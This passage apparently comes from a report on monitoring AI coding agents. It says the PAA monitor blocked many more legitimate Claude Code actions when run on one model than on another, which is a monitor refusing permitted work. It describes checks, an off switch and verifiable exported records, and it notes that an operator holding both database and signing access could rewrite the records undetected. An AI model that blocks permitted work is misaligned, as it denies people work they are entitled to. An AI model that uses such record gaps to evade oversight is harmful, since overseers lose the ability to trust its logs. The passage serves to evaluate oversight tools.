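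Approving a monitor's permissions doesn't show that the monitor works. PAA blocked far more legitimate Claude Code actions with GPT-5.5 than with Claude Sonnet 5, so a company has to retest its monitor whenever it changes the model, just as it does with the agent.

Oswal and Cadeddu apply the same identity checks, action checks and off switch to their own system's agents as to their customers' agents. Customers can also verify exported records with a separate tool, so they don't have to rely on the vendor's account of what happened. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing system could still rewrite the records. A customer could prove that the records had been rewritten only by comparing them with a copy exported earlier.
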